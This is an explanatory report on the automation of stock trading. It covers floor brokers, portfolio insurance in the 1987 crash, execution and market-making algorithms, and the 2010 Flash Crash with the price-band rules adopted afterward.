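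They found that trading got worse without the floor. The gap between buying and selling prices widened, and pricing errors grew. The University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works, put the increase in pricing errors at 2 to 6 per cent. Most of the benefit of floor brokers seemed to come around the open and close and early in the day. The researchers also looked for the cause using two partial reopenings with different arrangements. They concluded that people meeting in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack, much as Beunza and Millo's account would suggest. As a second reason, Roesch said that clients can leave a broker some freedom to decide how to trade.

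The timing of the closure complicates this comparison. On the same day, the Federal Reserve announced an enormous programme to support the bond market, and American share prices reached their lowest point of the crisis. New York lists more banks, oil companies and manufacturers than Nasdaq, so the programme may have affected its shares differently. The partial reopenings are less affected by this problem because they came at calmer times. Market makers' staff could also still supervise their algorithms from elsewhere during the closure, so the study measures the value of having people together on the floor, not of human supervision in general.

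In *Vestigial Tails?*, Hu and Murphy (2020) reached a less favourable conclusion about the closing auction, which sets the official price for each share at 4:00 p.m. Ordinary orders had to arrive by 3:50, but floor brokers could enter or change a special type, called a D-Order, until ten seconds before the close. The exchange published forecasts of the result as orders came in, but excluded the floor brokers' orders until 3:55.

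During the closure nobody could use D-Orders, and the forecasts improved. The matched volume that the exchange showed at 3:55 rose from 56 to 84 per cent of the final amount. The error in the forecast price shrank by about 31 per cent relative to Nasdaq. Both changes disappeared when the floor reopened.

Part of this improvement was almost automatic, since a forecast is more accurate when fewer people can change their orders after it. Hu and Murphy's stronger evidence comes from closing prices. Before the closure, about two-thirds of the price jump in New York's closing auction reversed by the next morning, compared with a third on Nasdaq. This suggests that many of the jumps came from a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers. In the later version of their paper, Hu and Murphy describe a trade-off in which investors get more time to adjust their orders but closing prices are less accurate.

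The two studies disagree about how useful the floor was at the end of the trading day, and neither is conclusive. Floor brokers may have been useful while their special privileges were harmful, which could explain the disagreement. The closure removed both at once, so their effects cannot be measured separately.

Markets Media's *Are Designated Market Makers Really Better in Stressed Markets?* reports that Nasdaq's prices were slightly steadier than New York's just before the close even while the floor was open, which counts against the claim that people calm the market. But Nasdaq's advantage grew by about 15 per cent in the week the floor closed, as one would expect if the floor had been helping to steady prices. In its own study, published during the closure, the exchange claimed that floor traders saved investors millions of dollars a day, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange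 trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*. The exchange had an interest in that conclusion, since the floor set it apart from its rivals and D-Orders earned it extra fees.

Floor brokers still have the privilege of trading late, but their work has become more automated since then. Lichoulas (2025), in *NYSE Closing Auction*, reports that from 29 August 2025 they entered all their D-Orders through outside software that automates the job. In September 2025, D-Orders made up about 60 per cent of the interest building up before the close in the large companies she studied. As brokers switched to the software, the share of D-Orders arriving in the last ten seconds allowed rose from 4.45 to 13.4 per cent.

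## Trading decisions: from program trading in 1987 to high-frequency firms

A matching computer pairs orders, but a person or program must first decide what to buy or sell, and when. By the mid-1980s, some large investors were using formulas to make that decision, while the New York specialists still controlled when orders traded. By the 2010s, programs were choosing the trades at high-frequency trading firms, which hold shares briefly and depend on reacting faster than others.

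### Selling by formula

Portfolio insurance was a strategy for pension funds and other large investors that wanted to own shares without risking a big loss. A computer model calculated how much of the fund to hold in shares, and how much in cash, at each level of the market. The fund sold shares as prices fell and bought them as prices rose.

Most models came from the mathematics of stock options. Fischer Black and Robert Jones published a simpler version in 1987. The fund chooses a floor, the lowest value it can accept, and holds

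shares = m × (V − F)

where V is the total value of the fund, F is the floor and m is a multiplier chosen in advance. Suppose a fund has $100 million, a floor of $70 million and a multiplier of 3.

| | Shares before selling | Cash before selling | Total | Shares the rule allows | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $90m | $10m | $100m | $90m | None |
| Share prices fall 10% | $81m | $10m | $91m | $63m | $18m |
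| They fall another 10% | $56.7m | $28m | $84.7m | $44.1m | $12.6m |

The first sale is about a fifth of the fund, which is close to actual practice. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady Commission, found that under a typical model, a fund would sell more than 20 per cent of its portfolio after a 10 per cent fall.

One fund can follow this rule safely because its sales hardly move the market. But by October 1987 portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. Even with $60 billion covered, each 1 per cent fall in prices required about $1.2 billion of sales.

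Suppose that selling $1.2 billion of shares pushes prices down by another 0.5 per cent. The insured funds then have to sell $0.6 billion more, which pushes prices down by 0.25 per cent, and so on. The total fall is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 per cent.

If frightened buyers withdraw, so that the same sale lowers prices by 0.8 per cent, the total fall is 1 / (1 − 0.8), or 5 per cent. These price effects are invented, but they show why the danger depended on how many funds used the rule and how many buyers were left. The funds had also bought more shares than they otherwise would have, because they expected to be able to sell quickly.

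### 19 October 1987

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell about 10 per cent between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October. Disappointing trade figures had pushed up interest rates, and members of Congress had proposed ending tax benefits for takeovers. By then, according to their models, the insurers should have made at least $12 billion of sales, but they had made less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70 per cent of the client's remaining shares. Other traders could work out that the insurers had more to sell, so they sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

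Most insurers sold index futures in Chicago, not shares in New York. An index future is a contract whose value follows a list of shares, so selling it protects a fund much as selling the shares would, but faster and more cheaply. When heavy selling made the futures cheaper than the shares, other firms bought the futures and sold the shares. This trade, called index arbitrage, was one form of program trading, the buying or selling of many different shares at once. The firms sent the share orders through the New York exchange's DOT system. Index arbitrage normally keeps the two prices close together, but on Monday 19 October it also carried the insurers' selling from Chicago to New York.

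| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 9:30 | Almost $500 million of sell orders build up in DOT |
| 9:30 to 10:30 | Many specialists cannot open trading in their shares. The index still uses Friday's prices for those shares, so the futures look far too cheap, and arbitrageurs sell shares |
| From 10:50 | The arbitrageurs realise they have sold for less than they expected and rush to buy futures, which sets off a rally |
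| 11:40 to 2:00 | Insurers sell about $1.3 billion in futures and $900 million in shares. The Dow falls by almost 9 per cent |
| After 2:00 | Delays in DOT drive arbitrageurs away, and the futures fall far below the shares |
| 2:45 to 4:00 | The Dow falls by almost 300 points |

The Dow closed down 508 points, or 22.6 per cent. Insurers had sold $4 billion of futures, and three of them had sold nearly $2 billion of shares. Together, these sales made up about 15 per cent of the $41 billion traded in the two markets, but were only a small fraction of what the insurers would have sold if they had followed their models.

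The Brady Commission concluded that "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by insurers and a few mutual funds had set off further selling by others. It regarded index arbitrage as the way selling pressure spread, not the main cause.

People could still have refused to sell, and one institution stopped at about 2:00 p.m. after selling 13 batches of shares, each worth just under $100 million. But a fund that overruled its model would have given up the protection it was paying for, so the formula largely determined whether it sold, even where a person still placed the order.

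### Other explanations, and the curbs

*Stock Market Crashes* (1993), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston article, calls this account the Cascade Theory and describes it as perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. A committee appointed by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, put more weight on delays in New York. Its *Final Report* (1988) argued that late openings and slow reporting had distorted the gap between futures and shares, making the futures look cheaper than they were. The exchange had an interest in defending its product, but the Brady Commission also found that out-of-date prices had misled arbitrageurs that morning. Correcting for the delays changes the interpretation of the price gap, but not the record of how much the insurers sold.

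A stronger objection is that share prices also collapsed where there was little program trading. The economist Richard Roll found in 1988 that 19 of 23 national markets fell by more than 20 per cent in October 1987. Markets also crashed before computers existed. In 1929 the Dow fell by 12.8 per cent on one day and 11.7 per cent on the next. Robert Shiller, who sent questionnaires to investors within days of the 1987 crash, found that many had been reacting to the fall in prices. Frightened investors can sell as prices fall, much as the portfolio insurers did, without using a formula.

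Program trading probably made the 1987 crash faster and deeper in the United States, but it doesn't explain why share prices fell around the world.

The next morning, the New York exchange imposed the first curb, barring brokers from using DOT for index arbitrage on their own accounts. This stopped one source of selling, but it also left fewer arbitrageurs to buy the futures, which fell by 27 per cent between 10:00 a.m. and 12:15 p.m. The low futures prices discouraged people from buying shares.

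Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* notes that exchanges later adopted rules for pausing trading when prices fall rapidly. The first of these circuit breakers, introduced in 1988, stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points. From 1990 the New York exchange also restricted index arbitrage on any day the Dow moved 50 points. Arbitrageurs could then sell a share only after its price had ticked up, or buy it only after its price had ticked down. Fifty points was about 1.7 per cent of the Dow in mid-1990 but only about 0.5 per cent by 1998, so the restriction came to apply on many ordinary days. The exchange switched to a percentage threshold in 1999 and dropped the rule in 2007.

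Portfolio insurance lost most of its customers after the crash. The funds that used it had been promised that they could always sell at close to the latest price, but on 19 October many could not.

### The machine that typed

Some rules were still written as if a person would enter each order. Thomas Peterffy, a Hungarian-born programmer who later founded the brokerage Interactive Brokers, ran into one in 1987.

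Kestenbaum (2015) tells the story in *We Built A Robot That Types*, based on an interview with Peterffy. Peterffy had a Nasdaq terminal, on which traders were supposed to type their orders. His engineers cut into its wiring and connected it to their own computer, which chose the trades and sent them. A Nasdaq official came to see how one terminal could trade so much. He later told Peterffy that all orders had to come through the keyboard, and gave him a week to comply. The engineers built a machine with rubber fingers that pressed the keys.

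This is Peterffy's own account, and it seems to have no independent confirmation. New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) carried an earlier version, but that came from the same national network, so it is not a separate check. Both versions say that Peterffy finally took people out of the loop in 1987. SIFMA's short biography, *Thomas Peterffy*, says he was running an automated trading system for options about five years earlier. The biography is consistent with his account if the earlier system calculated prices while people on the exchange floor still made the trades.

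If the story is accurate, the machine complied with the rule but removed any check the rule provided, because a person typing an order might notice that it was absurd, while the rubber fingers would type whatever the computer sent. In the 1990s, exchanges began to let traders connect their computers directly.

### Splitting a large order

Most large investors still choose their own shares but leave the timing of the purchases to an execution algorithm. The algorithm often buys more near the open and the close, when trading is usually busiest.

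Suppose a fund wants to buy 100,000 shares of a company on a day when the program's forecast for total trading volume is two million shares. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Time | Expected trading | Purchases by volume | Share of trading | Share of trading with equal purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30–10:30 | 480,000 | 24,000 | 5% | 3.2% |
| 10:30–11:30 | 280,000 | 14,000 | 5% | 5.5% |
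| 11:30–12:30 | 220,000 | 11,000 | 5% | 7.0% |
| 12:30–1:30 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 5% | 7.7% |
| 1:30–2:30 | 220,000 | 11,000 | 5% | 7.0% |
| 2:30–3:30 | 260,000 | 13,000 | 5% | 5.9% |
| 3:30–4:00 | 340,000 | 17,000 | 5% | 2.3% |

If the fund bought equal amounts throughout the day, it would account for a much larger share of trading at lunchtime and be more likely to push up the price. Buying in proportion to market volume also brings the fund's average price close to the market's volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the total money spent on the shares that day divided by the number traded. Investors often judge brokers against the VWAP.

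The forecast can be wrong. If bad news doubles the trading in the first hour, a program that follows the timetable still buys 24,000 shares. Another version buys 5 per cent of the shares actually traded, so it would buy 48,000. This keeps its orders inconspicuous, but it also makes the program trade faster when a market is in trouble, which mattered in the crash of 6 May 2010.

If the price rises all day, a fund that matches the average still pays more than it would have at the start. An "implementation shortfall" program instead compares what the fund pays with the price when it decided to buy. If the price was $50.00 then and the fund pays $50.06 on average, the shortfall on 100,000 shares is $6,000. Buying faster reduces the risk that the price will rise before the fund finishes, but it also pushes the price up more, so the program has to balance the two. According to Greenwich (2021),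 a consultancy, implementation shortfall and VWAP were two of the three most popular types of algorithm in 2020, and implementation shortfall accounted for 20 per cent of the volume that investors traded by algorithm.

These programs took over much of the broker's judgement about when to approach the market. A volume forecast cannot replace a specialist's hint that many others are already trying to buy, but using one costs very little and doesn't reveal the order to anyone.

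### Automated market making

Market makers, the dealers who quote prices to buy and sell a share, had more of their work automated than investors did. They earn the spread between the two prices. A program doing this job has to estimate what the share is worth, set both prices, and avoid accumulating too many shares.

Suppose the program values a share at $20.00 and is willing to buy at $19.99 and sell at $20.01. It earns two cents each time it buys and then resells one. If sellers arrive first and it ends up with 1,000 shares, a fall in the price could cost far more than it earns from the spread. A simple rule for limiting that risk is

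midpoint = v − k × q

where v is the estimated value, q is the number of shares held and k sets how strongly the program reacts. If k is one cent per 1,000 shares, the midpoint drops to $19.99 and the quotes become $19.98 and $20.00. Buyers now find the offer more attractive and sellers find the bid less so, which helps the program get rid of its shares.

Speed matters because the estimated value keeps changing. If index futures jump and the share is now worth $20.05, the program has to cancel its offer at $20.01 before somebody else accepts it. If it is too slow, it loses four cents a share, as much as it earns from buying and reselling two shares. A faster firm can avoid that loss and also profit by trading on its rivals' outdated quotes before they cancel them.

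Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured such races on the London Stock Exchange. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. A person takes at least 20,000 times as long, about a fifth of a second, to react to something on a screen.

A firm that required a trader to approve each quote would therefore lose these races to firms that did not. Its managers might trust the trader's judgement over the program's, but that would not help if the quote had gone by the time he approved it. Each firm that removed the approval step made it more expensive for its rivals to keep theirs.

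Slower firms could still trade by quoting wider spreads or accepting that faster firms would sometimes trade against their outdated orders. Aquilina and colleagues found that firms outside the six most active racers supplied 58 per cent of the shares that others took in races, so many slower firms were still trading.

The new market makers also lacked the specialists' formal obligation to stand between buyers and sellers. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2018) note in *Automation, Intermediation and the Flash Crash* that firms without this obligation increasingly did that job. These firms were free to stop when it became risky.

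### Whether investors gained

Trading became cheaper as programs spread, but that alone does not show that the programs caused the drop. Exchanges also began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar, and new exchanges competed on fees. Firms may also use programs more for shares that are already cheap to trade.

Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity*, got round this problem by using the New York exchange's gradual switch to automatic quotes in 2003, which gave programs fresher information. The exchange switched six heavily traded shares in January, about 200 more over the next two months, and the rest in May. This let them compare shares that had switched with shares that had not. They measured algorithmic trading by the number of electronic messages for every $100 of shares traded.

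As algorithmic trading increased after the switch, spreads narrowed for large companies' shares and dealers lost less to better-informed traders. Hendershott and colleagues concluded that algorithmic trading had caused the improvement, though the evidence for small companies was much weaker. Dealers kept part of the gain, at least at first.

The study's design is convincing for the change it examined, but it measured all algorithmic trading together, including programs that split investors' orders. It also covered a fairly calm period, before firms competed over millionths of a second. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) likewise found that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but noted studies in which some types worsened periods of stress.

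Before Aquilina and colleagues' study, the cost of the speed race was hard to measure because exchanges' ordinary records leave out failed orders, so they show who won a race but not who lost. The researchers obtained every message sent to the London exchange concerning 350 large companies, including failed orders. The data covered 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and contained 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

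Firms raced to trade the shares of each of the 100 largest companies an average of 537 times a day, about once a minute. The average race was worth only about £2, and in around a fifth of races the winner lost money within a second. But races accounted for 22 per cent of the trading in those companies, and six firms won 82 per cent of the races.

Market makers recover what they lose in races by charging everyone a wider spread. The researchers put the cost at about 0.5 basis points of the value traded, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. They estimated that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17 per cent. Exchanges could do this by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and matching them all at a single price, so that arriving a few microseconds earlier would bring no advantage.

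They also estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's stock markets, though that figure is less certain because it extends nine weeks of data from one exchange to markets with different rules. The study is compatible with the finding that automation made trading cheaper, since investors could have gained overall while losing some of the gain to the race. Peterffy told Kestenbaum that automation had made trading much cheaper, but that saving three milliseconds on an order had "absolutely no social value".

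### How much trading is automatic

Nearly all shares in the main markets now trade electronically, but that includes orders people type into their phones. Automated trades are harder to count, partly because regulators' definitions differ, and good recent figures are scarce.

The SEC wrote in 2010 that estimates typically put high-frequency trading at half or more of American share volume. The European Securities and Markets Authority's 2014 study of nine countries put it at 24 per cent of the value traded when counting only specialised firms, and 43 per cent when including other firms whose orders behaved in the same way. These figures leave out many execution algorithms, which the SEC's *Equity Market Structure Literature Review* (2014) distinguishes from high-frequency trading. The share of trading in which no person decides on each order must therefore be higher, and in the United States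 it is very probably well over half.

Futures trading also became largely automated. MacKenzie (2015) describes the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic market in 2010 as mainly algorithms, with some people still trading by keyboard and mouse.

### The trader's new job

MIT Technology Review reported that Goldman Sachs's American share-trading desk in New York had 600 traders in 2000 and two in 2017, with 200 computer engineers supporting the programs that did most of the trading. These figures cover only that desk. The bank still employed people to deal with clients and to trade assets that are rarely traded, because there is less data for building programs to trade them.

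High-frequency firms never needed large trading desks. Virtu Financial, one of the biggest, had 151 employees at the end of 2013 and traded more than 10,000 different shares and other instruments. Its staff could not follow each instrument as closely as a specialist had followed his few shares.

Much of the skill moved into building the programs. For a 2018 article, Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, interviewed 194 people in the markets, including 54 who worked in high-frequency trading. He found that their programs relied on a few main kinds of signal, such as a move in index futures or a surplus of buy orders in the order book. People have to find such signals, test them on past data and notice when they stop working. The old floor trader's ability to judge a colleague's voice did little to help with this work, and many of the newcomers had trained in physics,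 mathematics or computing.

The people who watch the programs during the day monitor the firm's holdings, profits and losses, and whether its data and connections are working. They can make the programs more cautious before an important announcement or switch one off. This is supervisory control, but it has a difficulty that pilots don't face, because a program can work well and still lose money on almost half its trades.

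Aquilina and colleagues cite Virtu's chief executive as saying that only about 51 or 52 per cent of its trades were profitable. Suppose a program wins $1 on 51.5 per cent of its trades and loses $1 on the rest. Over a day of 10,000 independent trades, it would earn $300 on average, with a standard deviation of about $100. It would lose money only when its result fell three standard deviations below average, which would happen on about one day in 740. Virtu reported one losing day in 1,238 between 2009 and 2013.

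A supervisor therefore learns almost nothing from one bad trade and has to judge the program by its results over thousands. Bainbridge had predicted that a person overseeing a faster and better decision-maker could judge only whether the results looked acceptable. The calculation also assumes that the trades are independent. If a faulty program makes the same mistake on every trade, the losses no longer cancel out and can grow large before the supervisor realizes they are not ordinary bad luck.

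## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 5.5 per cent in five minutes and regained most of that within half an hour. Before prices recovered, shares in some healthy companies traded for a cent. Nobody has shown that any of the trading programs involved malfunctioned, and the one usually blamed was following its user's instructions.

The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published in September 2010 by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets.

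### From 2:32 to 3:08

The trouble began in the E-mini, an index future based on the S&P 500, a list of 500 large American companies. The E-mini trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computer, and one contract was then worth about $55,000. A mutual fund group wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. It used an execution algorithm set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. For a trade within the previous year, the same group had combined trading by hand with several algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

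| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 | Worries about Greek debt have pushed the Dow down by about 2.5 per cent. Buy orders in the E-mini's order book are below half their morning level |
| 2:32 | The fund group's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency firms, which have bought about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The price drops by about 3 per cent |
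| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The same firms trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price drops by another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1 per cent of the morning's level. The exchange's computer pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:47 | The Dow reaches its low, about 9.2 per cent below the previous day's close. Some individual shares are still collapsing |
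| About 2:51 | The fund group's program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price, and most shares trade normally |

The pause came from a safeguard against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the next stop order. If such a chain would move the E-mini's price more than six index points, the computer stops matching orders. Traders can still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new price. CME Group, the exchange's owner, said that just before the pause the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. After the pause it rose by more than 40 points.

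The timing suggests that the pause helped, though one event cannot show what would have happened without it. The pause did not stop the fund group's program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall and sold the other 40,000 in the next few minutes, mostly while prices were rising. The program's selling did much less damage once buyers had returned.

Arbitrageurs spread the selling from Chicago to the share markets, as they had in 1987, but this time they sold exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds whose own shares trade on an exchange, as well as individual shares. Many buyers of individual shares and ETFs then withdrew, and sell orders reached "stub quotes", offers to buy at a cent or to sell at $100,000. Market makers entered these quotes to meet a formal duty to quote both a buying and a selling price, and never expected anyone to trade at them.

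Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges cancelled them. If a share had been at $40 at 2:40, a sale at $15.99 was cancelled but a sale at $16.01 stood, so some investors who had sold at less than half the 2:40 price could not have their trades reversed.

### Selling 9 per cent of the volume

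The fund group's instruction made its program sell faster as trading volume rose, although it looks cautious because a program that makes up only 9 per cent of trading should not dominate the market. In the three days before the crash, about 2.4 million E-mini contracts changed hands in each 405-minute trading session, or about 5,900 a minute. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken roughly two hours and twenty minutes. It took about 20 minutes because volume had shot up.

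Trading volume can rise without more people wanting to buy and keep what is being sold. If the program sells a contract to a fast trader, who sells it to a second, who sells it to a third, the program counts three trades and sells more, even though the contract still has no lasting buyer.

Suppose that everyone else trades B contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells leads to k trades in total, including the first sale. The program's sales then settle at

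s = 0.09 × B / (1 − 0.09 × k)

contracts a minute. With B at 20,000, an invented figure, the results are as follows.

| Trades for each contract sold (k) | Program's sales per minute | Minutes to sell 75,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,978 | 38 |
| 5 | 3,273 | 23 |
| 8 | 6,429 | 12 |
| 12 | Grows without limit | – |

In the second row, the program begins by selling 1,800 contracts. Those sales lead to 9,000 trades, so the minute's volume is 29,000 and the program next sells 2,610, then about 2,975, and so on towards 3,273. Once k exceeds about 11, each round of selling is larger than the last.

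The 14 seconds before the pause looked much like this, with fast traders exchanging thousands of contracts and keeping hardly any. But volume also rose because frightened investors were selling and bargain hunters were buying, so the loop explains only part of the program's speed. A price limit would have broken the loop. The program's user might also have broken it by watching the screen, but would have had only 13 minutes between the start of the sale and the pause.

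### What the high-frequency firms did

The best evidence on the fast traders comes from *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017). The paper uses audit-trail data that identify the buying and selling accounts in every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. More than 15,000 accounts traded.

The researchers sorted the accounts by behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if it regularly bought and sold without accumulating much. On average over the first three days, its end-of-day position could be no more than 5 per cent of its trading volume, and its holdings during the day could typically stray from that position by no more than 0.5 per cent of volume. An account trading 10,000 contracts a day could therefore end the day with a position of up to 500 contracts and usually had to stay within about 50 of that final position. The researchers labelled the 16 most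 active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest, nearly 200, Market Makers. They based the labels on the earlier days, so an account kept its label even if it behaved differently in the crash.

They then compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. On ordinary days the High Frequency Traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, while the Market Makers did the reverse. Of the two groups, only the Market Makers changed their pattern during the crash.

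Based on that finding, the fast firms did not change their behaviour in the panic, but their usual trading could still have made the fall worse. They normally sold as prices fell and never held more than about 4,000 contracts. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers wanted to buy. The fast firms could not absorb that difference within their usual limits, and when they sold some of the contracts they had bought, they added to the selling pressure.

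The version of the paper that circulated in October 2010 concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but that their responses had "exacerbated market volatility". The published summary omits that judgement, although the paper still reports that these firms sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices fell further. The regulators based part of their account on the original version of the paper, so the paper and the regulators' account do not independently confirm each other.

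The data also leave out orders that never traded, so they cannot show who cancelled buy orders as the book emptied, which is an important question about the fast firms.

### Was the fund group to blame?

The joint report described the seller only as a large fundamental trader. Press reports identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. According to CNNMoney (2010), the firm said that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that the firm put its sales at about 1 per cent of the day's volume.

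The percentage is about right but makes the order look smaller than it was, because the day's volume includes contracts that fast firms bought and resold many times. The two groups of intermediaries that Kirilenko and colleagues identified never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, less than a twelfth of the order. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* calls the order "large but basically unremarkable", and the firm had made similar trades for decades. But the order produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year, and the firm placed it on an afternoon when traders were nervous, using an unusually crude instruction.

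Another objection came from Nanex, a market-data company, which argued that the program had only posted offers and waited for somebody to accept them, never selling at whatever price buyers were offering. If so, it would be harder to blame the program for driving the price down. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who analysed the seller's own trades, found that about half of its orders waited for a buyer and half took the best available price.

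Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, offer their own explanation, which is that arbitrage between the E-mini and other markets broke down. They call their evidence suggestive. Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller in Chicago with buyers in other markets. If they stop, the seller can reach only the buyers in Chicago, and selling becomes extremely expensive. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, an article about the research, compares the breakdown to the mild tremors that precede an earthquake's damaging waves and recommends monitoring it.

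Kirilenko and colleagues found that traders who were probably doing this arbitrage absorbed most of the imbalance between long-term buyers and sellers, which seems to conflict with the previous finding. Both findings can be right if the arbitrageurs bought heavily at first and stopped shortly before the worst of the fall. They may have stopped because they had trouble trading. According to slides by SEC and CFTC (2010) staff, Nasdaq stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange important for ETFs, at 2:37. An exchange may do this when another responds too slowly.

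In 2026, the SEC proposed repealing Regulation NMS's ban on most trade-throughs, partly because it thought the ban had encouraged new exchanges and split up trading. It also considers the ban unnecessary now that markets are so closely connected. Menkveld and Yueshen's account is a reason for caution about this second argument, because traders may stop using those connections when they matter most.

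### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 American prosecutors announced charges against Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel. His program kept large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they would rarely trade. The exchange showed everyone the orders within ten price steps of the last trade, but not who had placed them. Other traders could therefore see a great deal of apparent selling without knowing that it came from one man.

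On 6 May these orders totalled as much as $200 million and made up at least a fifth of the sell orders in the book. Sarao cancelled them at about 2:40, some five minutes before the pause. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

His guilty plea established that he had spoofed the market, but not how much his spoofing contributed to the crash. His orders may have discouraged buyers while the order book was thinning. However, he had used the same methods on many other days without a crash, and the steepest part of the fall came after he had removed the orders. The regulators' 2010 report did not mention spoofing. In a later study of the order book, Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin considered him an unlikely cause and gave more weight to the fund group's order and market conditions that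 day.

More than one of these explanations can be true, although people have argued over a single culprit. A thin market, a very large sell order executed without regard to price, and intermediaries with small position limits would be enough to produce a sharp fall. Spoofing and a breakdown in arbitrage could each have made it worse. No one has found a way to measure how much each factor contributed.

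### The people who switched off

In the share markets, many firms had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved too far. When the systems paused at around 2:45, staff had to decide whether to restart them. They did not know whether the prices were real, whether their data were reliable, or whether a catastrophe had occurred that they had not heard about.

The exchanges' practice of cancelling extreme trades gave dealers another reason to stay out of the market. Suppose a share had been worth $40, and a dealer buys 1,000 of them at $15 in the panic and resells them at $30. The exchange cancels the purchase but lets the sale stand. The dealer now owes 1,000 shares and may have to buy them at $40, losing $10,000 instead of making $15,000.

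Some market makers widened their quotes, and a significant number stopped trading. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so they could follow only some of their shares. Dealers who usually filled small investors' orders themselves began sending those orders to the exchanges, just as buyers there were disappearing. Bainbridge's concern that automation hands control back to people at the worst moment fits this well, though the staff mainly lacked time and information. Stopping was sensible for each firm, but together the firms that stopped left some shares with no real buyers.

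Designated market makers at the New York Stock Exchange still ran auctions by hand when trading was disrupted, so the exchange had people ready to take over. The SEC and CFTC slides show that on 6 May it suspended automatic trading in far more stocks than on an average day.

CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), published four days later, argued that this slower mode had made things worse. Regulation NMS did not protect New York's manual quotes, so sell orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers. CME cited three shares that kept falling there. The New York exchange replied that it had not had to cancel any of its trades. Procter & Gamble fell to about $39 elsewhere but only to about $56 in New York.

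Both claims can be true, because slowing one exchange protects the investors who trade there but can send other orders to exchanges with worse prices. CME could stop the whole E-mini market for five seconds because the contract traded nowhere else, whereas the New York Stock Exchange could slow only its own part of the share market. Its slower mode cannot explain most of the extreme prices, since about 70 per cent of the securities with cancelled trades were ETFs, and most of those were listed on NYSE Arca, which had no trading floor.

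### Price bands and circuit breakers

In 2010, a circuit breaker already existed for the whole share market, but it stopped trading only if the Dow fell 10 per cent. Schapiro (2010), the SEC's chairman, told the Senate that the fall on 6 May was not large enough. It also came too late, because a 10 per cent fall after 2:30 p.m. did not stop trading.

Within weeks, the exchanges began halting trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. About 30 of the 500 had fallen that far on 6 May, according to Investment Executive's *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 ‘flash crash’*. The exchanges later extended the rule to other shares and ETFs, and the SEC banned stub quotes. But the halts came after a bad trade, and a single mistaken trade could trigger one.

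In April 2013 the exchanges began replacing them with price bands, under a system called limit up–limit down. It works in steps:

1. A computer calculates a share's average price over the previous five minutes, say $40.
2. It sets a band around that average, normally 5 per cent either way for large companies and 10 per cent for most others. For a large company, the band here runs from $38 to $42.
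3. Exchanges reject trades outside the band. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $38, sellers have 15 seconds to find buyers there.
4. If the offers remain, trading in the share stops everywhere for at least five minutes, and the exchange that lists it reopens it with an auction.

As long as the exchanges enforce the band, a share cannot drop to a cent in seconds, but it can still fall a long way over an hour because the band follows the average price.

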